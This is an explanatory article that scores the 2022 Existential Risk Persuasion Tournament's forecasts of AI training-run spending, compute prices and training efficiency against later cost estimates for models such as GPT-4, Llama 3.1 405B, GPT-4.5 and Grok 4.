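# How the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI training compute, training cost and investment, scored against what happened

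## What the tournament asked about AI inputs, and what it predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting competition, from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were either experts in fields connected with threats to humanity, such as artificial intelligence, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change, or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. They estimated the chance of catastrophes as far off as 2100 and forecast many nearer, more measurable things, including the inputs to AI progress: how much the largest AI computation would cost, how cheap computing would become, and how quickly researchers would learn to get the same result with less computing.

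Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Developers usually do many smaller trial runs before the one that produces the finished model. Researchers use the term "final training run" to exclude these trials, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, does in its cost estimates. A developer can get more from a run by spending more money, paying less for each operation, or finding a method that needs fewer operations, and FRI asked about all three.

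The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set deadlines at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050 for the questions on spending and the price of computing. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a review of the first results, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The next large group is due in 2030.

### The participants and the procedure

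The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, led the project. His research team's recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, describes a plan for teams that would mix specialists with superforecasters, with everyone competing on both accuracy and how persuasively they argued. According to Bridget Williams, co-author of FRI's post on the tournament's biological questions, some of the superforecasters had received the label in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, and the rest had finished near the top of later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc. Superforecasters had shown their skill on questions with horizons of up to about two years. The 2024 deadlines fell 26 months after the XPT closed, slightly beyond that range, and the 2030 and 2050 deadlines were far beyond it.

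FRI's publications give different counts of superforecasters and experts among the 169 people. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as do FRI's posts on AI inputs, while Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's count must be right, because Williams also records that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament began. The two numbers were most likely swapped in the other posts.

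FRI recruited the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, so they were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists take rapid AI progress very seriously, so any bias in the sample would probably have raised the experts' forecasts of AI spending. A sample of unusually sceptical experts is therefore an unlikely explanation for low expert forecasts.

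Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then put them in teams, which discussed the questions in writing, agreed on a team forecast and combined their arguments in a shared document. Each document was supposed to include the best case for the team's median, plausible cases for going lower or higher, and the main points of disagreement. The published medians come from the last of the tournament's four stages. FRI also offered bonuses for things it could measure immediately, because it would have to wait decades to score forecasts for 2050. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes payments to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also correctly guessed what other participants would predict.

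*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views on the major risks. Forecasts of AI spending moved more. A reader who went through the charts in FRI's full report noted, in the comments under a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

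Participants discussing the Forecasting Research Institute announcement cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Some recalled slow exchanges in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The three questions

FRI intended these questions for use with "biological anchors", a model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution. The estimate depends on how much computation such a system would take, hardware prices, willingness to spend and the efficiency of training methods. *XPT forecasts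 on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, matches questions 46, 47 and 48 of the tournament to the parts of Cotra's model that change over time.

In Question 46, FRI asked "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment", with the same three deadlines. "Compute" means only the computation, so it excludes salaries and data. "Experiment" is a looser term than "training run", so a series of trial runs might count as one experiment. Hadshar treats the question as being about the most expensive training run, which is the natural reading and makes the forecasts comparable with published cost estimates.

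Two of the resolution rules affect scoring. Unreleased models counted, so the true answer could be a training run that outsiders knew nothing about. If no authoritative source existed, a panel of experts would decide. The designers evidently foresaw that AI companies might not publish what they spend.

Some forecasters probably did not take in the rule about unreleased models. Cotra had guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one, which should have pushed forecasts up. Hadshar found no sign that participants adjusted for this, and could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misunderstood the rule. FRI's full report lists, among the arguments for lower forecasts, that the most expensive experiments might never become public, although under the rules as written that is no reason to go lower.

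For Question 47, FRI asked for the lowest price of 1 GFLOPS, in 2021 US dollars, "with a widely-used processor" in 2024, 2030 and 2050. GFLOPS is a measure of speed, a billion operations per second, unlike FLOP, which is a quantity of work. The price was the chip's retail price when it first went on sale. Large AI companies pay less. Cotra put their discount at a factor of two to three, and Hadshar thinks this accounts for most of the gap between Cotra's figure for 2025 and the XPT's for 2024.

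A price per GFLOPS is the price of a machine, whereas the biological anchors model needs the price of an operation. To get from one to the other, let *p* be the price of 1 GFLOPS, *T* the number of seconds the machine works before its owner retires it, and *u* the share of its full speed that it achieves in practice. Then

FLOP per dollar = 10⁹ × *u* × *T* / *p*.

As an illustration, if 1 GFLOPS costs three cents and the machine works for three years (about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) at a third of its full speed, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. If the machine works for six years at the same price, the result doubles. FRI converted the answers to question 47 into FLOP per dollar, so any score for that figure depends on the conversion as well as the forecast.

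In Question 48, FRI asked by what factor "training efficiency on ImageNet classification" would exceed that of AlexNet, with deadlines only at the end of 2024 and of 2030. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and AlexNet is the neural network whose success at classifying them in 2012 set off the modern boom in AI. If a later method reaches AlexNet's accuracy with a hundredth of the operations, training efficiency has improved by a factor of 100. The measure is clear but narrow, since it covers one old image-recognition task at a time when money and attention were moving to language models. Some forecasters also noted that the reference source was rarely updated, and one team noticed that nobody seemed to have submitted an entry to OpenAI's public leaderboard for such results, so a deadline could pass without anyone having made the measurement.

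The XPT appears to have had no question on the size of the largest training run in FLOP. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) looked for forecasts to use in a second model, from Epoch AI, and found only one other XPT question on compute, number 47, on prices. Training compute is probably the most closely watched number in the field, but an XPT forecast of it has to be calculated by multiplying forecast spending by the amount of compute a dollar would buy.

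### Percentiles, bands and the number of forecasters

For each date, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster whose 95th percentile for spending in 2024 is $70 million thinks there is a 95% chance that the true figure will be $70 million or less. The 50th percentile is the forecaster's median, and they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. FRI then took the median across each group for each percentile separately, so "the superforecaster median" is the median of the superforecasters' 50th percentiles.

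The 90% band runs from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th percentile. It describes how uncertain a typical member of the group was, and shows little about how far members disagreed. If three forecasters gave 95th percentiles of $50 million, $70 million and $900 million, the top of the band would be $70 million and would not reflect the third forecaster's view that a boom was possible. If FRI had pooled such forecasts into one distribution, the upper end would have been far higher. For a related reason, Hadshar warns that the XPT bands are not directly comparable with the intervals Epoch AI publishes. If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, about one outcome in ten should fall outside such bands, half of those above and half below, so a single miss proves little.

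The groups behind these medians were small. Each of the three questions was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, a little over a third of those who entered, and by 14 to 21 experts. Only 5 to 7 of these experts specialised in AI, which FRI judged too few to analyse separately, so the "expert" figures below cover every kind of expert in the tournament. About two thirds of the experts who answered the questions on spending and efficiency worked on AI or on existential risk in general, and the rest worked on biosecurity, nuclear weapons or climate change. Turnout was low, probably because the questions were optional. In biology, for example, Williams notes that participants had to answer only three of the tournament's 14 questions.

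The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has released the anonymised forecasts and the full text of the questions in a package called *xpt-lib*, so anyone can check the medians. According to the package's notes, the tournament's website sometimes logged a person's five percentiles a few seconds apart, which led FRI to leave out valid forecasts in a handful of cases. In groups of 15 or 20, even a few omissions could shift a median somewhat, but hardly by enough to matter for errors of a factor of two or more.

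### The forecasts

The table gives the forecasts for all three questions. The 2050 values and the experts' doubling and halving times are calculated from growth rates that FRI published, as explained below.

| Quantity | Superforecasters: median (90% band) | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q46: compute cost of the largest run, 2024 | $35 million ($10 million to $70 million) | median $60 million |
| Q46: the same, 2030 | about $100 million | median about $180 million |
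| Q46: the same, 2050 (implied) | about $300 million ($50 million to $1 billion) | – |
| Q46: doubling time of spending, 2024–2050 | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) | band 3.9 to 12.5 years |
| Q47: FLOP per dollar, 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | – |
| Q47: halving time of the price of computing, 2024–2050 | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) | – |
| Q48: halving time of the compute needed for a fixed result, 2024–2030 | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) | band 1.3 to 2.0 years |

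For 2030, Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, gives the two groups' expectations together, as roughly $100 million to $180 million. In the table, the lower figure is assumed to be the superforecasters' because they were also lower for 2024. FRI's full report is roughly consistent with this, since it classes forecasts under $40 million for 2024 and under $110 million for 2030 as the lower ones.

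Hadshar inferred the doubling times, which participants did not submit, by assuming constant growth between a group's figures for 2024 and 2050. Reversing the calculation gives the 2050 figure. One doubling every 8.4 years makes 26 / 8.4 = 3.1 doublings over the 26 years, which multiplies the 2024 figure of $35 million by 2³·¹, or about 8.5, to give $299 million. The upper end of the band starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years, reaching $1.03 billion in 2050. The lower end starts at $10 million and doubles every 11.2 years, reaching $50 million.

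In the second of the two posts, Hadshar expresses the superforecasters' band as growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, which gives a way to check this. Over twenty-six years, $10 million growing at 6.4% a year becomes $50 million, and $70 million growing at 11% becomes about $1.06 billion, so the two sets of figures agree to within rounding. The results are also very close to $50 million, $300 million and $1 billion, the kind of round numbers that people enter as forecasts.

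In October 2022, the typical superforecaster thought it 95% likely that no AI training run by 2050 would have cost much more than $1 billion in computing. In 2020, Cotra had forecast that the cost would reach $1 billion by 2025, a quarter of a century sooner. By August 2022, Cotra thought that outcome somewhat less likely because technology companies had suffered in a market downturn.

If the superforecasters' median for 2030 was $100 million, they expected growth in spending to slow. Spending would nearly triple in the six years after 2024, doubling about every four years, then triple again in the twenty years to 2050, doubling only every twelve or thirteen years. Steady doubling every 8.4 years would have brought spending to only $57 million by 2030, so scoring the superforecasters on that single doubling time makes their forecast for the 2020s look lower than it was.

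The band around the doubling time is also narrower than it should be. FRI calculated its ends by joining the 5th percentile for 2024 to the 5th percentile for 2050, and the 95th to the 95th, which leaves out the possibility that spending starts low and ends high. For example, growth from $10 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2050 is about 19% a year, above the 11% at the top of the published range, even though both amounts lie inside or at the edge of the superforecasters' bands.

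The two groups made similar forecasts for spending in 2024. The experts' median of $60 million was 1.7 times the superforecasters' median, but within the superforecasters' band. The experts were much less sure of the long-run trend than the superforecasters were. Hadshar gives the experts' band for yearly growth as 5.7% to 19.5%, which over 26 years would multiply spending by about four at the low end and about a hundred at the high end. A typical expert therefore allowed for the possibility that training runs would reach many billions of dollars, while a typical superforecaster hardly did.

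The superforecasters predicted that a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2024. The top of their range was about four times the bottom, which is fairly confident for a quantity that depends on a single best chip. In the long run, they expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, making it about 80 times cheaper by 2050 than in 2024. Their range for that improvement ran from about 11 times to about 1,000 times, so they were more uncertain about the long-run price of computing than about long-run spending.

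Efficiency is the one input on which the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra. They expected the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet to halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, while Cotra had used 2 to 3.5 years. Hadshar attributes much of the gap to the difference in subject, since Cotra expected faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than towards transformative AI. The superforecasters' band ran from 1.5 to 3.4 years, so they thought efficiency could easily improve more slowly than their median but was unlikely to improve much faster. The experts' band, 0.15 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year (a halving roughly every 1.3 to 2 years), is a little faster and overlaps with it.

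The superforecasters' medians imply that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what $35 million buys at 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The tournament did not ask for this figure directly, and it is rougher than the two forecasts it comes from. The price is a retail price, which the largest developers do not pay, and the people who answered question 46 were not necessarily the same as those who answered question 47. Multiplying the ends of the two bands would not give a valid band for the product, because that would assume that high spending and cheap computing always go together.

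### What the forecasts implied for AI timelines

Errors in these inputs matter because people use the inputs to estimate when very powerful AI will arrive. With Cotra's inputs, the biological anchors model gives about a 46% chance that the computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. Hadshar replaced the inputs that the XPT covered with the superforecasters' medians, left the rest of the model unchanged, and got about 20%. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050, Cotra's estimate in 2020, to about 2090. Of the replaced inputs, spending growth contributed most to the difference.

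Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the computation required from the observed relation between model size and performance, responds similarly. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend past trends, the median arrival date is 2036. Hadshar found that the experts' inputs moved it to 2052 and the superforecasters' to 2065, and that spending growth again mattered most, followed closely by efficiency. The starting level of spending had very little effect. An error of a few tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 forecast therefore barely changes the arrival date in these models, while an error in the growth rate can shift it by decades.

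The forecasters would probably have rejected both models. In a survey at the end of the tournament, FRI defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds the previous annual record by more than 15%. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070, and the median expert 16%. Even with the superforecasters' cautious figures for money, hardware and efficiency, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

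## How to establish what the largest training runs cost

Scoring the spending forecasts requires knowing what the largest training runs cost, which the companies that pay for them rarely disclose. Outside researchers estimate it from what they can learn about the number of chips, how long the chips ran, and what such chips cost to buy or rent. Published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of twenty, partly because the facts are uncertain but mostly because people use "cost" to mean several different things.

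### Four meanings of "cost"

A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most developers use Nvidia graphics processors, such as the A100 and its successor, the H100, while Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. The usual unit for costing a run is the chip-hour, meaning one chip working for one hour.

Rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price cloud companies charge for those chips. The price is hard to choose because customers can often pay much less than the list price, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* by asking cloud companies for custom quotes. They used the price for a three-year commitment because they thought a developer could negotiate something close to it even for a shorter rental.

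A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones come out. Amortised cost is the value lost during the run, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value as fast as the price of computing performance falls, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that after one year a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price. If *V* is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the servers and the network, and *H* is the number of chip-hours, then

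hardware cost ≈ *V* × (*H* / 8,760) × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the yearly rate of loss. As an illustration, a chip that cost $30,000 with its share of the servers and network is worth about $21,700 a year later, and from then on it loses about 80 cents for every hour it works.

Unless it rents, a developer must buy the whole cluster before it can start training. The purchase price is a good guide to who can afford to compete, but it is misleading as the cost of one model because the developer can use the same chips for years afterwards.

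The all-in cost also includes staff pay and the experiments that led up to the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was thin and came mostly from older, more open projects. The developers of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, estimated that they used roughly twice as much computing in total as in their largest run. In BLOOM, a public research project, smaller versions of the model took about 63% of the computing. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, and staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of it.

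### What GPT-4 cost under each measure

GPT-4 is the best model for comparing the measures, because researchers have estimated its training cost in more ways than any other model's. It is also relevant to the tournament because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, while the XPT was still running, and released it in March 2023.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final training run | $40 million |
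| Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the final training run | $43 million |
| Rental cost of the final training run | about $80 million |
| Amortised hardware, final run and experiments | $90 million |
| All-in cost, with staff | about $140 million to $190 million |
| OpenAI's own remark, coverage unstated | "more than" $100 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $800 million |

The $40 million, $90 million and $800 million are estimates by Cottier and colleagues. The purchase price is so much larger than the amortised cost because the final run used up only about a twentieth of the cluster's value. The rental figure in the table, $80 million, is approximate. It is double the $40 million amortised cost because, across the models they studied, rental prices gave costs about twice as high as amortisation did. The all-in range is also calculated from their results. For four models, they found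 that hardware made up 47% to 64% of the full development cost, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of between $141 million and $191 million.

Epoch AI called its earlier estimate of $43 million for GPT-4 a tentative guess. It then projected that figure forward at past growth rates to get $61 million for the largest run of 2023. Hadshar compared the XPT forecasts with "current spending" of $60 million, which comes from this projection and is not the cost of any particular run in 2023. Hadshar's post also gives $50 million as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 in August 2022. The differences between $40 million, $43 million and $50 million are well within the error of any of these methods.

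OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024). He did not say what that covered, though people often quote it as the true figure because it comes from the company that paid. If it included experiments and salaries, it agrees well with the estimates in the table, where the all-in cost is well above $100 million. If Altman meant only the computing for the final run, then the estimate of $40 million is much too low, and $80 million is also too low. The first reading seems more likely, because an executive asked what a model cost would naturally think of the whole project, but his remark doesn't rule out the second.

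### Which measure fits question 46

Question 46 covers only the cost of computing, which rules out the all-in cost. The cluster's purchase price is also a poor measure, because a developer that trains a model for three months on a new cluster uses only part of the cluster's useful life on that experiment.

Rental cost fits the wording better than amortised cost. OpenAI owned little hardware in 2024 and rented its computing, so the rent is what it spent. A company that trains on its own chips can't rent them out or use them for something else at the same time, and the rental price is a fair measure of that loss. Rental cost is also easier to check, because anyone who knows the chip-hours can multiply them by a market price, whereas amortised cost depends on a choice about how fast chips lose value.

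Cottier and colleagues prefer amortised cost for the largest models, arguing that big developers either own their hardware or have private deals, so public cloud prices overstate what they pay. This is a good argument against using list prices, but a weaker one against using the prices that large customers negotiate. There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. Cottier and colleagues found two models for which both the computing and the bill were public. Meta's team trained OPT-175B for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in all. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was $0.7 million, so rental was much closer. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project budget was about $1.2 million. The rental estimate was $2 million and the amortised estimate was $0.8 million, so amortisation was closer. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases. Both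 projects were small compared with GPT-4, so they are a weak guide to what OpenAI or Google pays.

The choice of measure matters much more for chips that nobody can buy. Google does not sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost Google. For the TPU v4 they used roughly $5,200, the geometric mean of its manufacturing cost (about $2,200) and the price of an equally fast graphics processor (about $12,100). This gave Gemini Ultra, the largest of the models Google announced in December 2023, an amortised cost of $30 million, less than GPT-4, even though its training took more than twice as many operations. At rental prices the order reverses. *Cost Stack*, an unsigned web page that shows no workings, lists Gemini Ultra at about $191 million and GPT-4 at $78 million to $100 million. The page is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but one would expect a large gap, since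 the rental price of a TPU includes Google's profit and its amortised cost does not. Google could hardly have rented out so many chips at once at full price, so the right figure for question 46 is probably between $30 million and $191 million.

If the panel judging the question counted a model's trial runs as part of the same "experiment", the cost would roughly double, by Cottier and colleagues' median estimate. More recent evidence suggests that experiments take an even larger share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 23% and 12% at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Those totals include basic research and unreleased models, so the cost of developing one model is not simply ten times the cost of its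 final run.

### From operations to dollars

When a developer publishes the number of operations in a training run but not the bill, the rental cost follows from a short formula, which Denain and Wu set out:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying peak speed, in operations per second, by utilisation and then by 3,600 gives the operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars.

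Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good model to try this on, because Meta disclosed its training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour,

so the run took about 26.7 million chip-hours. At $2 each, they cost $53 million. Epoch AI puts the amortised cost of the same run at $50 million, so for this model the two measures nearly agree.

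The estimated cost rises in proportion to the assumed price and falls as the assumed utilisation rises. At 40% utilisation, a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour gives a cost of $40 million to $80 million. At $2 an hour, the cost is $71 million with 30% utilisation and $43 million with 50%. So even an outsider who knew the exact compute could estimate the rental cost only to within a factor of about two.

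Utilisation is harder to guess for newer models. Developers now follow the main stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. The chips spend much of this stage generating attempts, which they do far less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5% utilisation, an operation costs eight times as much as at 40%. For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, estimating cost from chip-hours is therefore much safer than estimating it from FLOP.

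### GPT-4.5, priced from its cluster

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its compute. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it skipped the first half of the formula and estimated the chip-hours directly. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate to judge the number of chips. It thought the run had probably begun in May 2024 and ended in September. For each quantity it gave an 80% range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

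| Quantity | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Multiplying the three low values together, and by 24 to convert days to hours, gives $130 million. The high values give $1.19 billion. These two numbers are much too far apart to be an 80% range for the cost. Each low value has a one in ten chance of being too high, so if the three errors are independent, the chance that all three quantities are at or below their low values is one in a thousand. Usually a high value for one partly cancels a low value for another. For instance, the cluster may have been smaller than Epoch AI thought, while the run lasted longer.

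Working with ratios gives a better range. The geometric midpoints of the three ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of $392 million. The ends of the ranges differ from their midpoints by factors of 1.58, 1.35 and 1.41. Multiplying these factors gives 3.0, which reproduces the extreme costs of $130 million and $1.19 billion. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetrical when measured as ratios), the logarithms of the factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a factor of only 1.9. The 80% range for the cost is therefore about $205 million to $750 million, and the two extremes enclose about 97% of the probability. If the run was short because the cluster was large, which is plausible, the range should be narrower still.

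Epoch AI's central figure of about $400 million is in line with the midpoints and with what is known of OpenAI's other models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period cost about $500 million. Subtracting $400 million for GPT-4.5 leaves about $100 million for the rest. The next largest model was probably GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI's upper estimate is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the assumptions used above for Llama, that much compute would cost $70 million. Epoch AI produced all of these estimates, so their agreement shows consistency more than it independently confirms the figure.

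If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 before the tournament's deadline at the end of 2024 and released it two months after it. Question 46 included unreleased models, so GPT-4.5 would count toward 2024.

### Grok 4

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, about nine times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and cost $490 million.

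Epoch AI estimated the chip-hours from xAI's statements about training its previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up from it. It describes xAI's public statements as often vague and the chip-hours as very uncertain. For the rental cost, it used a price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. For the amortised cost, it estimated how long the chips would keep their value, charged the run for its share of that time, and added the cost of electricity. It estimated electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and all the equipment around the chips. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, this came to between $25 million and $62 million, a small part of the total.

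Both methods gave $490 million. They start from the same figure of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is no evidence that this figure is right. It does suggest that by 2025 renting an H100 cost about as much as owning one. Cottier and colleagues, using prices up to 2023, had found a twofold gap. The choice between rental and amortised cost therefore matters a good deal for GPT-4 but hardly at all for Grok 4.

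### Disclosed and inferred figures

The table lists the most expensive training runs that have a published cost or estimate, for models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4 is the only model known to have been trained in 2022 at a similar cost. According to Epoch AI, the most expensive model released in 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at $5 million.

| Model | Trained | Released | Cost and method | Disclosed or inferred |
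|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | finished August 2022 | March 2023 | $40 million amortised; about $80 million rental | inferred |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | by December 2023 | December 2023 | $30 million amortised | inferred, including the price of the chips |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | by June 2024 | June 2024 | a few tens of millions of dollars, method unstated | cost disclosed roughly, compute inferred |
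| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | by July 2024 | July 2024 | $53 million rental; $50 million amortised | compute disclosed, cost inferred |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | by August 2024 | August 2024 | $30 million amortised | inferred |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | probably May to September 2024 | February 2025 | about $400 million rental | inferred from the cluster |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | by July 2025 | July 2025 | $490 million by either method | inferred from partial company statements |

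No company in the table has published an itemised cost for its run. Meta came closest by publishing a FLOP count, which anyone can convert to dollars by guessing the utilisation and price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", but the company did not publish the compute. Epoch AI inferred 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, a method it labels as low in precision. With the same assumptions as for Llama, the formula converts that to about $51 million. This is reassuringly consistent with Amodei's remark, though "a few" tens of millions could mean almost anything from $20 million to $60 million.

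The inferred figures have wide margins of error. For their amortised estimates, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central value for models trained on graphics processors, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. GPT-4 could therefore have cost between $12 million and $160 million, and Gemini Ultra between $6 million and $150 million. These ranges don't include disagreement about which measure to use. The margins are too wide to rank the models up to mid-2024 reliably, but the central estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are about eight to ten times that for Llama 3.1 405B, so only a large error would place either of them among the earlier models.

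Newer models do not always cost more to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is not in the table because, according to Epoch AI, its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the experiments behind it probably used more.

The table leaves out any run that nobody outside the company knows about, but such runs counted towards question 46. There is some reason to think they might exist. In April 2024 Amodei said that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, more than twice the central estimate for GPT-4.5. He was in a position to know Anthropic's plans, and perhaps something of its rivals', but this was a prediction, and no published estimate for 2024 supports it. Because undisclosed runs may be missing, the 2024 figures are best read as a lower limit on the true answer.

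Grok 4 probably still had the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database in July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to that month, finds that the highest cost in the database has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, which is close to the rounded $500 million that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4. The database is poor evidence that nobody had spent more by then, because Epoch AI estimates costs for only some models and adds others later. Its published list of training costs goes straight from Grok-2, at $30 million, to Grok 4, with no entry for GPT-4.5.

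## Scoring the training-cost forecasts

The most expensive training run that any company finished by the end of 2024 was probably GPT-4.5, at about $400 million. The superforecasters' median forecast for that date was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, so both groups were far too low if the GPT-4.5 estimate is right. If only runs with disclosed costs or compute count, the most expensive was Llama 3.1 405B, at about $53 million, and both groups did well. The rules of Question 46 favour counting GPT-4.5, but the score then depends heavily on evidence that companies have not published.

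### The 2024 forecasts against GPT-4.5

By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 about three months before the deadline of 31 December 2024.

Prices have risen since forecasters entered their figures in 2022, so this section converts the outcome to 2021 dollars, the base year FRI set for Question 47. US consumer prices rose about 16% between 2021 and 2024, which reduces the outcome from $400 million to $345 million. Using 2021 instead of 2022 as the base year slightly favors the forecasters because it makes the outcome smaller.

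The error in orders of magnitude is

error = log₁₀(outcome / forecast).

An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too low, and a negative error means it was too high. The superforecasters' error was log₁₀(345 / 35) = 0.99, so their median was too low by a factor of 9.9. The experts' error was 0.76, a factor of 5.8. Without the inflation adjustment, the errors would be 1.06 and 0.82, so the choice of base year hardly matters.

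The uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost matters more. The 80% range, $205 million to $750 million, is $177 million to $648 million in 2021 dollars. Across that range, the superforecasters' error is between 0.70 and 1.27, and the experts' is between 0.47 and 1.03.

The superforecasters' 90% band ended at $70 million. The lowest cost that Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5 allow is $130 million, or $112 million in 2021 dollars, which is still 1.6 times the top of the band. The band was also narrow, since the 95th percentile was only twice the median. On a lognormal curve with that spread, $345 million is more than five standard deviations above the median. The curve only roughly represents what people believed, but a typical superforecaster seems to have given a run of this size almost no chance.

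The experts' ranges may have come closer to including the outcome because, as Hadshar notes, they tended to be wider on these questions. But the experts' 95th percentile would have had to be nearly six times their median to include GPT-4.5's cost.

### The same forecasts against disclosed runs

At rental prices, Llama 3.1 405B cost $53 million to train, or $46 million in 2021 dollars. The superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about 1.3 and the experts' was too high by about the same factor, giving errors of 0.12 and −0.12. On the same lognormal curve, the outcome would be at about the superforecasters' 74th percentile, which is unremarkable.

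| Run taken as the answer | Cost in 2021 dollars | Superforecasters' error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, central estimate | $345 million | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.5, every input at its low end | $112 million | 0.51 | 0.27 |
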